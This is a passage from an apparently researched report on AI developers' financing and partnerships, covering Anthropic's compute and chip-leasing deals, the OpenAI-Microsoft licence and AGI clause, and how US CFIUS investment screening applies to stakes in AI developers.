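Cross-default can give a small creditor a lot of leverage. For example, a developer might miss a $200 million payment to a company that leases it chips. If its bank has lent it $10 billion on terms that treat any missed payment above $100 million as a default, the bank can then demand the whole loan. The lessor can offer to waive the missed payment, which would also end the bank's claim, in return for a large concession, such as a higher price or a promise to lease the next generation of chips from it. To find out whether this could happen at a real company, the reader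 has to compare the default clauses in its leases, notes and bank loans.

The largest financing document among Anthropic's exhibits covers the $42 billion of notes that Broadcom has agreed to accept in place of rent. Rijo explains that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. It can't use the notes to rent a competitor's chips or pay salaries. They work a little like an exclusivity clause because they make Broadcom's equipment easier to afford than anyone else's, though they don't forbid Anthropic from using other suppliers.

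A note carries 9 percent interest if Anthropic issues it in normal conditions and 13 percent if it does so during a "Breach Period", so a breach makes new rent more expensive. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

The name suggests a period in which Anthropic has failed to meet some obligation, but the trigger depends on the definition in the agreement (Exhibit 4.4 of the October filing). It matters a lot whether only unpaid rent counts or also a default to another creditor, and how long Anthropic has to fix the failure. The 13 percent rate implies that Broadcom may keep accepting notes during at least part of a breach, since otherwise there would be no new notes to charge it on. The remedies clause determines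 whether Broadcom can also refuse new notes, demand early repayment or take back the chips.

Broadcom's remedies are clearer in a separate deal, in which outside investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic's use. Epoch AI reports that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. The proceeds go to the investors, and Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on the safer part of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom could then control chips that Anthropic's models run on, but only after a default, and the possible $29 billion bill gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic solvent.

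Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another company set up to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom is supporting the value of the equipment up to the amount of the senior debt. Its role is still growing, and it is now Anthropic's chip supplier, lessor, lender, guarantor and shareholder. It sells more chips when Anthropic leases more equipment, but as a lender it may prefer that Anthropic lease less.

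Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Broadcom also disclosed its exposure, telling investors in an April filing that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Funding released by milestones

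Some investors promise a large sum but pay parts of it only when the developer reaches a target. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on compute capacity.

The two conditions give a developer different incentives. A revenue target makes it more costly to delay a model or turn away customers. Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A developer close to missing a target would find it harder to cut off such customers, even if the investor had never asked it to keep them. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has been in this position.

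A capacity target pushes the developer to expand, and the investor may have some influence over whether the developer meets it. Amazon, for example, is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest sources of compute. If the target counts capacity that Amazon delivers, a delay at Amazon could postpone Amazon's own payment to Anthropic. A well-drafted contract would treat the target as met, or extend the deadline, if the investor caused the delay, and readers can check for such a provision.

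Anthropic has needed this money less since its share sale in November 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the sale. The public offering and the suppliers' private purchase added about $105 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $236 billion. When Anthropic filed its October prospectus, Google and Amazon could still withhold $45 billion, about a fifth of that total. Of the two, only Google took part in the suppliers' purchase. Once such a purchase closes, the buyer can no longer withhold the money over a missed target. If Google's purchase counted towards its $30 billion, Google can now withhold less, so this is worth checking in the final prospectus.

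### The cost of moving to other chips

A developer whose supplier can end the contract on 90 days' notice has 90 days to find available capacity elsewhere and get its software running well there. Engineers tune a large model's software to a particular kind of chip and to the network that connects thousands of those chips. If the new capacity uses different chips, the engineers have to rewrite parts of the software, test that the results still match and work out why some tasks have become slower.

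SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of mismatched chips and delays in moving data between them, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It then rented the site to Anthropic. This is only indirect evidence about switching costs, because SpaceX was trying to make several sites work together, not to move a finished model from one kind of chip to another. But it does suggest that a developer can't treat chips in different places as interchangeable.

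Anthropic has already done much of the work needed to run its software on different chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, it uses Nvidia chips as well as chips designed by Google and Amazon, and in July it agreed to take up to two gigawatts of capacity from AMD, another chipmaker, which may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI has spread its orders too. James's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports that OpenAI uses Nvidia chips through several clouds and has committed to six gigawatts from AMD. A developer whose software runs on only one kind of chip would be in a weaker position than either company, even with an identical contract.

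Delivery time is a bigger obstacle to switching compute suppliers than software compatibility. AMD expects to deliver the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, but SpaceX could give notice on its first agreement in January.

### What the published totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $276 billion to $895 billion, mostly because they include different commitments. The lowest covers only the three cloud minimums. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for leases alone.

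| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $417 billion | Future compute and infrastructure leases in the October filing | Hoffman and colleagues |
| At least $518 billion | Infrastructure spending over the next decade, as reported in September | IT之家 |
| Roughly $800 billion | Compute commitments of all kinds in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
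| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September, nearly all for compute | Rijo |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same contracts more than once. The October filing left the overall figure blank, so the $800 billion was an estimate. The November amendment replaced it with a number from the company.

The largest total is the least firm. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of it depends on unmet conditions or on contracts that a party can already terminate. For instance, a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building. Another cloud company, Nscale, has to use its best efforts to find financing. In such cases, a bank or landlord that has no contract with Anthropic can determine whether Anthropic gets its chips.

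The remaining $681.6 billion is not necessarily fixed. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional part by the end of September 2027. SpaceX's fees from June to September 2027, after both agreements could have ended, would alone come to about $12.4 billion. So most of that cancelable spending must be either among the supposedly firm commitments or outside the total.

### OpenAI and its supplier-investors

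OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft, which invests in it, supplies it with compute and competes with it for users. In an early 2026 document for prospective investors, OpenAI said that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", CNBC reports. OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find enough other partners. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held a stake of about 27 percent, which it valued at $135 billion in October 2025.

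Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong. The warning is good evidence that OpenAI's finances depend on Microsoft, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft has used that dependence to change a decision about a model.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of funding from the Japanese investor SoftBank and two of its suppliers, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. Having more suppliers among its investors makes OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, but each new one may bring its own conditions. To assess the Amazon and Nvidia deals, someone would need to know, besides the total, how much of the money arrives up front, what OpenAI must achieve to get the rest, and how much it must spend on Amazon's cloud or Nvidia's chips.

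OpenAI put its compute commitments at roughly $665 billion through 2030, about 51 times its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. The figure is an estimate of spending over five years, while some of Anthropic's commitments run for about two decades, so comparing the two companies' totals is a poor way to judge which is under more pressure.

### When a supplier's threat is weak

A threat to withdraw compute is credible only if the supplier can afford to lose the customer's revenue. Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government did, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Udinmwen reports that the share was more than half with Google's rent included.

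SpaceX's letter to the SEC supports the opposite conclusion, since a company that can easily find new tenants has little to fear from losing one. Which account is right depends mostly on how scarce chips are. While they are scarce, SpaceX can rent the capacity to someone else and Anthropic will struggle to replace it. If they become plentiful, Anthropic can leave and SpaceX may be left with expensive empty buildings.

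Chips still seem to be scarce. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its longer contracts. That premium roughly measures what a developer pays for flexibility. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the $5.0 billion is close to what SpaceX earned from its largest customer in the same quarter, though neither company's filings connect the two.

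Long contracts reduce the danger of a sudden cut-off. Cape Fear Advisors find that, of the suppliers Anthropic names, only SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice. The others have committed capacity for years. But a long contract with a high minimum commitment prevents the developer from leaving. If the developer later needs a favour, such as a lower minimum in a bad year, the supplier can ask for something in return.

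Having several suppliers protects a developer against losing one only if the others have spare capacity. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centres open. But it expects to make nearly all the payments on its conditional contracts after September 2027, which suggests that most of that capacity will arrive after that date. From January, SpaceX can give notice to end its contract. If it did so while chips were still scarce, Anthropic would have to outbid other customers for compute or offer fewer services until the new data centres opened.

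## Reading the model licence and technical access terms

The main question when reading a model licence is what the licensee could still do if the developer stopped cooperating. A supplier can slow a developer down by no longer renting it chips, but a partner that holds a copy of the developer's model can keep using it even if the developer objects.

### What a licence can contain

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A licensee with hosted access sends requests to the model through an API, a channel that lets one program use another, but never receives the weights. The developer can refuse those requests, change the safeguards or shut the model down. A licensee that has the weights can run the model in its own data centres.

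| Term | What it gives the licensee | Can the licensee act without the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use of a finished model that the developer runs | No |
| Weights and inference code (the software that runs them) | Its own working copy of the model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning code and a right to modify | The means to change the model's behaviour, including its safeguards | Yes |
| Research methods | Knowledge of how to train similar models | Yes, if it has the staff and compute |
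| Right to build competing models | Freedom from an earlier promise not to compete | Yes, if it has the staff and compute |
| Exclusivity | A promise that the developer won't license or sell elsewhere | It can hold the developer to the promise or waive it |
| Duration and ending events | A date or event that ends its rights | It depends on who decides that the event has happened |

Even where the table has a "yes", the licence can restrict the model to the licensee's own products or require certain safeguards. But if the licensee breaks those terms, the developer has to find out and then go to court, whereas with hosted access the developer can turn the model off.

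Suppose a developer discovers in 2029 that one of its models gives dangerous help with biology, and decides to withdraw it from every customer. A partner with hosted access loses the model the same day. A partner with the weights and a licence to 2032 can keep running its copy unless the contract includes a duty to withdraw models on request. The reader should check whether the contract includes that duty and whether it requires the licensee to delete its copies when the licence ends.

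Research methods are the hardest thing for a developer to take back, because the licensee's engineers can't unlearn them. The methods are also easier to use if the licensee hires the developer's staff, which is partly why competition authorities have reviewed some licence-and-hire deals as mergers.

### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how these rights can change hands. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most work better than people.

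The contract stayed secret for almost seven years. It became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's public charter.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied privately that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but that "we still get to retain autonomy to release our work ourselves" (The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists both). So OpenAI could still offer GPT-3 to customers despite the exclusive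 licence. Altman was trying to reassure a former backer, so he had a reason to play down what OpenAI had given up, but OpenAI did keep selling access to the model through its own API.

In these early years Microsoft gained power over where OpenAI ran its models, and Microsoft could use its own copies as it chose within the licence. OpenAI kept the power to decide when Microsoft's rights ran out. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board determined when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI systems.

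The companies renewed the exclusive cloud arrangement in 2023 and reportedly agreed on a different test for AGI. Willison cites a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made AGI easier to measure but much harder to reach, since $100 billion was more than seven times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

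### October 2025

By early 2025 Microsoft had given up exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a wider revision of the terms that changed who could make several decisions.

| Subject | New term | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft, which no longer depends on OpenAI's judgement alone |
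| Models and products | Microsoft's rights run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI | Microsoft |
| Research methods | Microsoft's rights end when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 at the latest | OpenAI, which gets a final date |
| Microsoft's own models | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others | Microsoft |
| Compute | Microsoft loses its right of first refusal, and OpenAI buys another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI gains a choice of suppliers and Microsoft a very large order |
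| API sales | They stay exclusive to Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Mostly Microsoft |
| Products with third parties | OpenAI may develop some jointly, and may offer those that are not APIs on any cloud | OpenAI |
| Consumer hardware | It falls outside Microsoft's rights | OpenAI |

Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news analysis of the deal. Microsoft seems to have used its veto over the restructuring to obtain seven years of rights over technology. A reader should therefore check what a partner can veto, even if none of those decisions concerns models.

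OpenAI noted that its recent funding rounds had reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent to about 27 percent. New investment dilutes a partner's shareholding but does not change its licence.

OpenAI said Microsoft's research rights cover the confidential methods used to develop OpenAI's models and systems. They exclude weights, model architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code, to which Microsoft retains separate rights. The earlier end date therefore applies to knowledge of how to make the next model, while Microsoft can apparently keep running and adapting existing models until 2032.

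The research category includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. So if OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release and kept it in-house, Microsoft might still have rights to it. It is unclear whether those rights would let Microsoft run the model or only study how OpenAI made it.

**Open weights.** OpenAI also announced that it could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, although OpenAI had already published two open-weight models that August. The companies haven't said publicly who checks the criteria, or whether a model has to be weak enough or strong enough to qualify. A limit on capability might reduce misuse. It would also protect the value of Microsoft's licence, since few customers would pay for a model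 they could download free. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for what many people would regard as a safety decision.

**Competing models.** Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI, but if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models are subject to compute thresholds. These seem to limit the size of a training run. OpenAI described them as far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably did little to restrict Microsoft at first.

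Microsoft has used this freedom to build its own advanced models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes as a result of the rewritten agreement. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the AI chief told staff in October 2026 that the company had trained a model better than OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. A licensee that can build a comparable model has less to lose if its licence ends, so any threat by the developer to end it is weaker.

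### The joint statement of February 2026

OpenAI's new funding from Amazon raised the question of what Amazon could sell without infringing Microsoft's rights. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, that OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips, and that Amazon's cloud would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

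On 27 February, the day of the funding announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of revenue, including revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. The companies also kept the same definition of AGI and the same process for verifying it, but did not publish the definition.

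Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request with no memory of earlier ones. If a product that OpenAI built with Amazon made such requests to an OpenAI model, those requests would run on Azure. Frontier would also stay on Azure. Amazon could therefore sell a product that ran partly in a competitor's data centres.

Neither company gained a new right that day, but Microsoft got public confirmation of its existing rights just as a rival invested. The arrangement left much to argue about, because an agent that remembers its user's work may still send many stateless requests in the background. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

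### April 2026

Two months later the companies removed the restriction. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it could sell all its products on any cloud, and that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains.

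OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The companies did not announce the percentage or the cap. Particle News, which aggregates other outlets' reports, puts the share at 20 percent and the cap at $38 billion. If those figures are right, the payments would end once OpenAI had earned $190 billion in revenue.

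So OpenAI could now choose where to sell its models, and Microsoft gained an income that a declaration of AGI couldn't cut off. Microsoft kept its own access to the models but could no longer stop OpenAI from offering them on other clouds.

OpenAI still has to launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide the features a product needs. This resembles the parity term that the FTC's staff found in 2024, except that Azure now comes first. Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so OpenAI might have to wait if Microsoft wanted to support a product but couldn't yet. The full contract may well set a deadline, which a reader with access to it could check.

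Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June, describes its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property as "including models and infrastructure". That seems broader than the "models and products" in the April announcement. The difference may be loose wording, but Microsoft is legally answerable to investors for what its annual report says, so the phrase deserves some weight.

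Microsoft also accounts for its stake using the equity method, which companies generally use under US accounting rules when they have significant influence over another company but don't control it. This is a useful clue when the contracts are secret, but the accounting test is separate and doesn't settle any question of screening law.

The annual report also shows that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI, about 7 percent of its revenue for the year, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) puts the share at nearly 11 percent in a single quarter, as reported in October. Microsoft would now lose a lot of income if it used its rights in a way that damaged OpenAI's sales.

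### Whether the AGI clause is really gone

Willison concludes that the April terms ended the AGI clause, because OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This seems right for payments, but the clause had already lost most of its effect on models and products in October 2025, when Microsoft obtained rights to systems built after AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the research methods are less clear. Under the October terms, those rights were to end when the expert panel verified AGI, or after 2030. The April announcement covers neither the rights nor the panel. OpenAI may therefore still be able to cut short Microsoft's access to its methods by declaring AGI and convincing the panel, or the companies may have dropped that term too. Someone advising on the deal would need the amended agreement to find out.

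### The AGI clause as leverage and as a safeguard

The original clause let OpenAI's board keep a very powerful system away from a company that answers to shareholders. It also gave OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and built products on its models, and the board could in principle deny it the most valuable ones by making a declaration. Fortune (2025) reports that observers saw this as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

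It is doubtful that OpenAI could have carried out the threat. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the definition was neither concrete nor easy to observe. It is unclear who counts as "most humans", whether anyone can measure economic value without deploying the system, and how to value many jobs. Microsoft would surely have contested a declaration in court. If the reported profit test applied, OpenAI was also far from meeting it.

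The supply contract weakened the threat further. While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, carrying out the threat would have meant cutting off the company whose data centres ran OpenAI's new system. The threat became more believable as OpenAI found other suppliers, so it makes sense that Microsoft wanted to limit the clause around that time. Microsoft evidently thought the panel and the longer licence were worth negotiating for, but outsiders can't tell how much it gave up for them because the companies settled many terms at once in October 2025.

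The clause had three weaknesses as a safeguard. First, it depended on a model's economic ability, but a model could help someone build a weapon long before it outperformed most people at most work. Second, it relied on a board that could resist pressure, and the events of November 2023 put that in doubt. Third, by OpenAI's description, the clause excluded AGI from the licence without taking back earlier technology, so Microsoft would have kept its copies of a model just short of AGI.

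The clause also gave both companies a financial reason to misjudge whether AGI had been reached, a question that matters for safety. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible. The expert panel would have helped, though OpenAI didn't announce who would choose its members. The April terms help more, because the revenue share no longer depends on that judgement.

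OpenAI lost its only publicly known contractual means of keeping a highly capable model from Microsoft. The October terms give Microsoft models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies have not published what these are or who decides whether they are adequate. At most, such guardrails would make Microsoft use a model carefully, whereas OpenAI could have refused to hand it over under the old clause.

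### Financial reports and technical access

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, yet under the 2025 terms it had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

Financial information includes revenue, cash, debts and budgets, while technical information covers how a developer designs, trains and tests its models. Under the CFIUS rules, access to material technical information that isn't public can help bring a minority investment under review. The rules exclude financial information about a company's performance from that category. A foreign investor's access to a description of the training method can therefore count towards a review when access to quarterly accounts would not, even if the number of shares is the same.

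Contracts often don't clearly separate financial reporting from technical access. An investor might have a right to quarterly accounts "and such other information as it may reasonably request". The accounts are ordinary financial reporting, but the "other information" could include model architectures unless another clause excludes technical material. When the investor is foreign, a careful drafter will usually add that exclusion. A reader who finds the broad wording without it should ask what the investor has requested and received.

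**Chip orders.** Some commercial data has technical content. Suppose a developer's budget shows that it has reserved 100,000 chips for one 90-day training run, and that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed on average, the run will use about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>

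An investor who sees a developer's budget can estimate the scale of the next model and roughly when it will be ready, but doesn't learn how to build one. Whether the budget legally counts as technical information may depend on the details, so it is safer to judge a document by what an expert could work out from it than by which department wrote it.

**Evaluation results.** Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. A summary score that will soon be public reveals little, but the full results may show which prompts defeat the safeguards or how to draw out a dangerous ability. A partner who sees the full results before release can also learn of a problem while it can still object to the release or press for it. A right to see test results before release can therefore matter more to safety than a right to see the weights afterwards.

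**Embedded engineers.** When a partner's engineers work inside a developer, they may learn things that no information-rights clause lists. One respondent told the FTC that such staff were the main way of passing on technology. For instance, they can learn which training methods failed, which could save a competitor months of work and may not appear in any document the developer hands over. Ending the arrangement stops further access, but the engineers keep what they have learned. The terms to look for cover who chooses the engineers, which systems they can open, what they may report to their employer, and whether they may join a competing project when they return.

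## Testing a deal under United States investment screening (CFIUS)

CFIUS is a committee of nine US government departments and offices, led by the Treasury. It can clear a foreign investment, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell. It could once review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. Congress extended its authority to some smaller stakes in 2018, and the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* put most of that change into effect in February 2020.

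The rules are in Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (31 CFR Part 800). CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, has all the definitions on one page, which helps because most of them depend on others. For a stake in an AI developer, they come down to five questions:

1. Is the investor a foreign person (§ 800.224)? If not, CFIUS has no jurisdiction.
2. Is the developer a US business (§ 800.252)? If not, the test ends here too.
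3. Could the deal give the investor control (§ 800.208)? If so, CFIUS can review it, whatever the developer's line of work.
4. If not, is the developer a TID US business (§ 800.248), meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data?
5. If it is, does the investor get equity together with a board or observer seat, certain technical information or a part in certain decisions (§ 800.211)? If so, the deal is a "covered investment" and CFIUS can review it.

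CFIUS may examine a deal that meets the test, but such deals usually go ahead. CFIUS reports that it received 207 full notices of covered deals in 2025. The parties abandoned their deal in ten cases, and the president prohibited the purchase in two.

### Foreign investors and American suppliers

A foreign person is a foreign national, government or company, or any entity that one of them controls or could control. A company organised under foreign law counts as foreign if its main place of business is abroad or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges, unless it shows that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. TSMC Partners, which bought non-voting stock in Anthropic in November 2026, is probably a foreign person because its Taiwanese parent controls it.

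CFIUS review depends first on whether the investor is foreign, which leaves the main gap in the law for anyone worried about outside influence on AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American companies that no foreigner controls, so CFIUS can't review their deals with AI developers, whatever the contracts say. Yet an Abu Dhabi fund with 1 percent of a developer and a board observer seat could face a full investigation. UK screening law can also cover domestic buyers.

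CFIUS can review an American supplier's deal only if a foreign person controls the supplier or uses it as a front. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company gives money to a US citizen, who buys an American business on its behalf. CFIUS can review that purchase because the parties designed it to get around the rules. In another example, unrelated foreign investors own 45 percent of a company organised abroad, and US nationals own the rest. The company is not a foreign person if no foreign investor controls it.

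"Excepted investors" from a few allied countries can skip questions 4 and 5, but CFIUS can still review a deal that might give them control. The list of countries has included Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom since 2022. An investor qualifies only if at least 75 percent of its directors and board observers are nationals of the United States or an excepted country, and any foreign holder of 10 percent or more of its votes or profits comes from an excepted country. For example, a London fund would not qualify if it owed 10 percent of its profits to a Gulf state.

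The second question, whether the developer is a US business, is usually easy to answer. A US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, regardless of who owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic both qualify. For a foreign developer, only the American branch or subsidiary counts. If a developer in Paris sold model access to American customers over the internet and had no staff or assets in the United States, it would probably fall outside the definition.

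### Control through a contract

eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the government's online text of the rule, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". The holder doesn't have to use the power. It can come from votes, board seats, proxies, a special share or a contract, and the rule sets no minimum shareholding.

The rule lists ten kinds of important matter. Several could easily arise in a compute deal, such as major spending, issuing shares or debt, entering or ending significant contracts, moving or substantially changing research facilities, choosing new lines of business, and appointing senior managers. The examples in the regulations show that an investor with strong rights can have control while holding little stock. The last row comes from CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*, the section on deals that give control.

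| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | One of seven board seats, plus listed minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | Two listed minority protections, plus an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |
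| 50 percent | Votes it has promised not to use for ten years | Yes |

CFIUS rules list several protections that minority shareholders commonly need to avoid being cheated, and none of these amounts to control by itself. They include vetoes over selling all or nearly all of the company's assets, voluntary bankruptcy, contracts with the majority owner, and changes to the investor's own class of stock. CFIUS decides case by case whether any other protection confers control, so a consent right that venture capital lawyers consider routine could still count as control if it isn't on the list.

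Model releases appear on neither list. A veto over the release of a developer's main model would probably count as a "similarly important" matter, since the company's revenue depends on that model. An exclusivity clause is harder to classify because it keeps the developer from signing significant contracts with other suppliers, yet companies routinely accept such clauses without being seen as giving up control. It would probably matter whether the investor can keep deciding whom the developer may deal with or the developer only agreed to the restriction once.

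CFIUS can also count several investors' stakes together. In one example, five unrelated foreigners own half the votes between them. They control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a bloc, but not otherwise. CFIUS also considers whether several investors belong to the same foreign state, which matters for a country like the United Arab Emirates that invests through more than one fund.

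### When an AI developer is a TID US business

Most outside stakes in large AI developers are too small and carry too few rights to give control, so the fourth question often decides the case. A developer can become a TID US business through its technology or the personal data it holds. It is less likely to become one through infrastructure, since the regulation's examples are assets such as pipelines, port terminals and internet exchange points.

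**Technology.** eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines the term almost entirely by reference to other lists, mainly of export-controlled items. These include weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens, and items on the Commerce Control List controlled for reasons such as national security or regional stability. A company has to produce, design, test, manufacture or develop such an item, not just buy it. In one example, a manufacturer that buys a critical component and checks only whether it fits its product is not a TID US business. A developer that rents export-controlled chips is in a similar position, but one that designs its own advanced chips, as OpenAI has done with Broadcom, may well qualify.

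The status of model weights is less clear. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added entry 4E091 to its control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The training run estimated earlier from a developer's chip order would use about three times that many. In May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule containing the entry and told its officials not to enforce it.

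An announcement like that does not remove an entry from the list. The CFIUS definition covers items "included on" the list and controlled for the relevant reasons, and it doesn't mention enforcement. Someone assessing a deal therefore has to check whether the Commerce Department formally removed the entry and whether it has since adopted another. The mandatory filing rules use the list as it stood on the earliest of several dates in the deal, normally when the parties sign a binding agreement. If no control on weights applied on that date, a company that makes only AI models would need some other listed technology to qualify.

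**Data.** The data route is more dependable. A US business qualifies if it holds identifiable data about US citizens in any of ten categories and has held such data on more than one million people at any point in the past year. The categories include health conditions, financial hardship, precise location and biometric templates such as voiceprints. The company can combine categories to pass one million, so financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 would be enough.

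A popular chatbot very likely passes this test because so many users describe their illnesses to it. The category for private messages seems a poorer fit, because it covers communications between users of a service whose main purposes include connecting people, and most chatbot conversations involve only one person. Anonymised data still counts if any party to the deal can work out whom it describes.

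The million-person minimum doesn't apply to a company that tailors its products to US agencies with intelligence, national security or homeland security responsibilities, or to their staff and contractors. Developers that sell special versions of their models to such agencies might qualify with data on far fewer people.

### Rights that bring in a small stake

An investment is covered only if the investor acquires equity and at least one of three rights. The equity stake can be any size, and some of the regulation's examples involve stakes of 4 percent.

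A board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director is enough to meet the test. CFIUS doesn't have to show that the observer influenced anything.

The second right is access to material nonpublic technical information. This covers details of critical infrastructure and unpublished information needed to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology. It doesn't cover financial accounts or bare progress reports. In one example, a fund that owns 5 percent of a company is told when the company finishes a prototype but gets no technical details, so it doesn't have this access. A notice that a developer had finished training a model seems similar.

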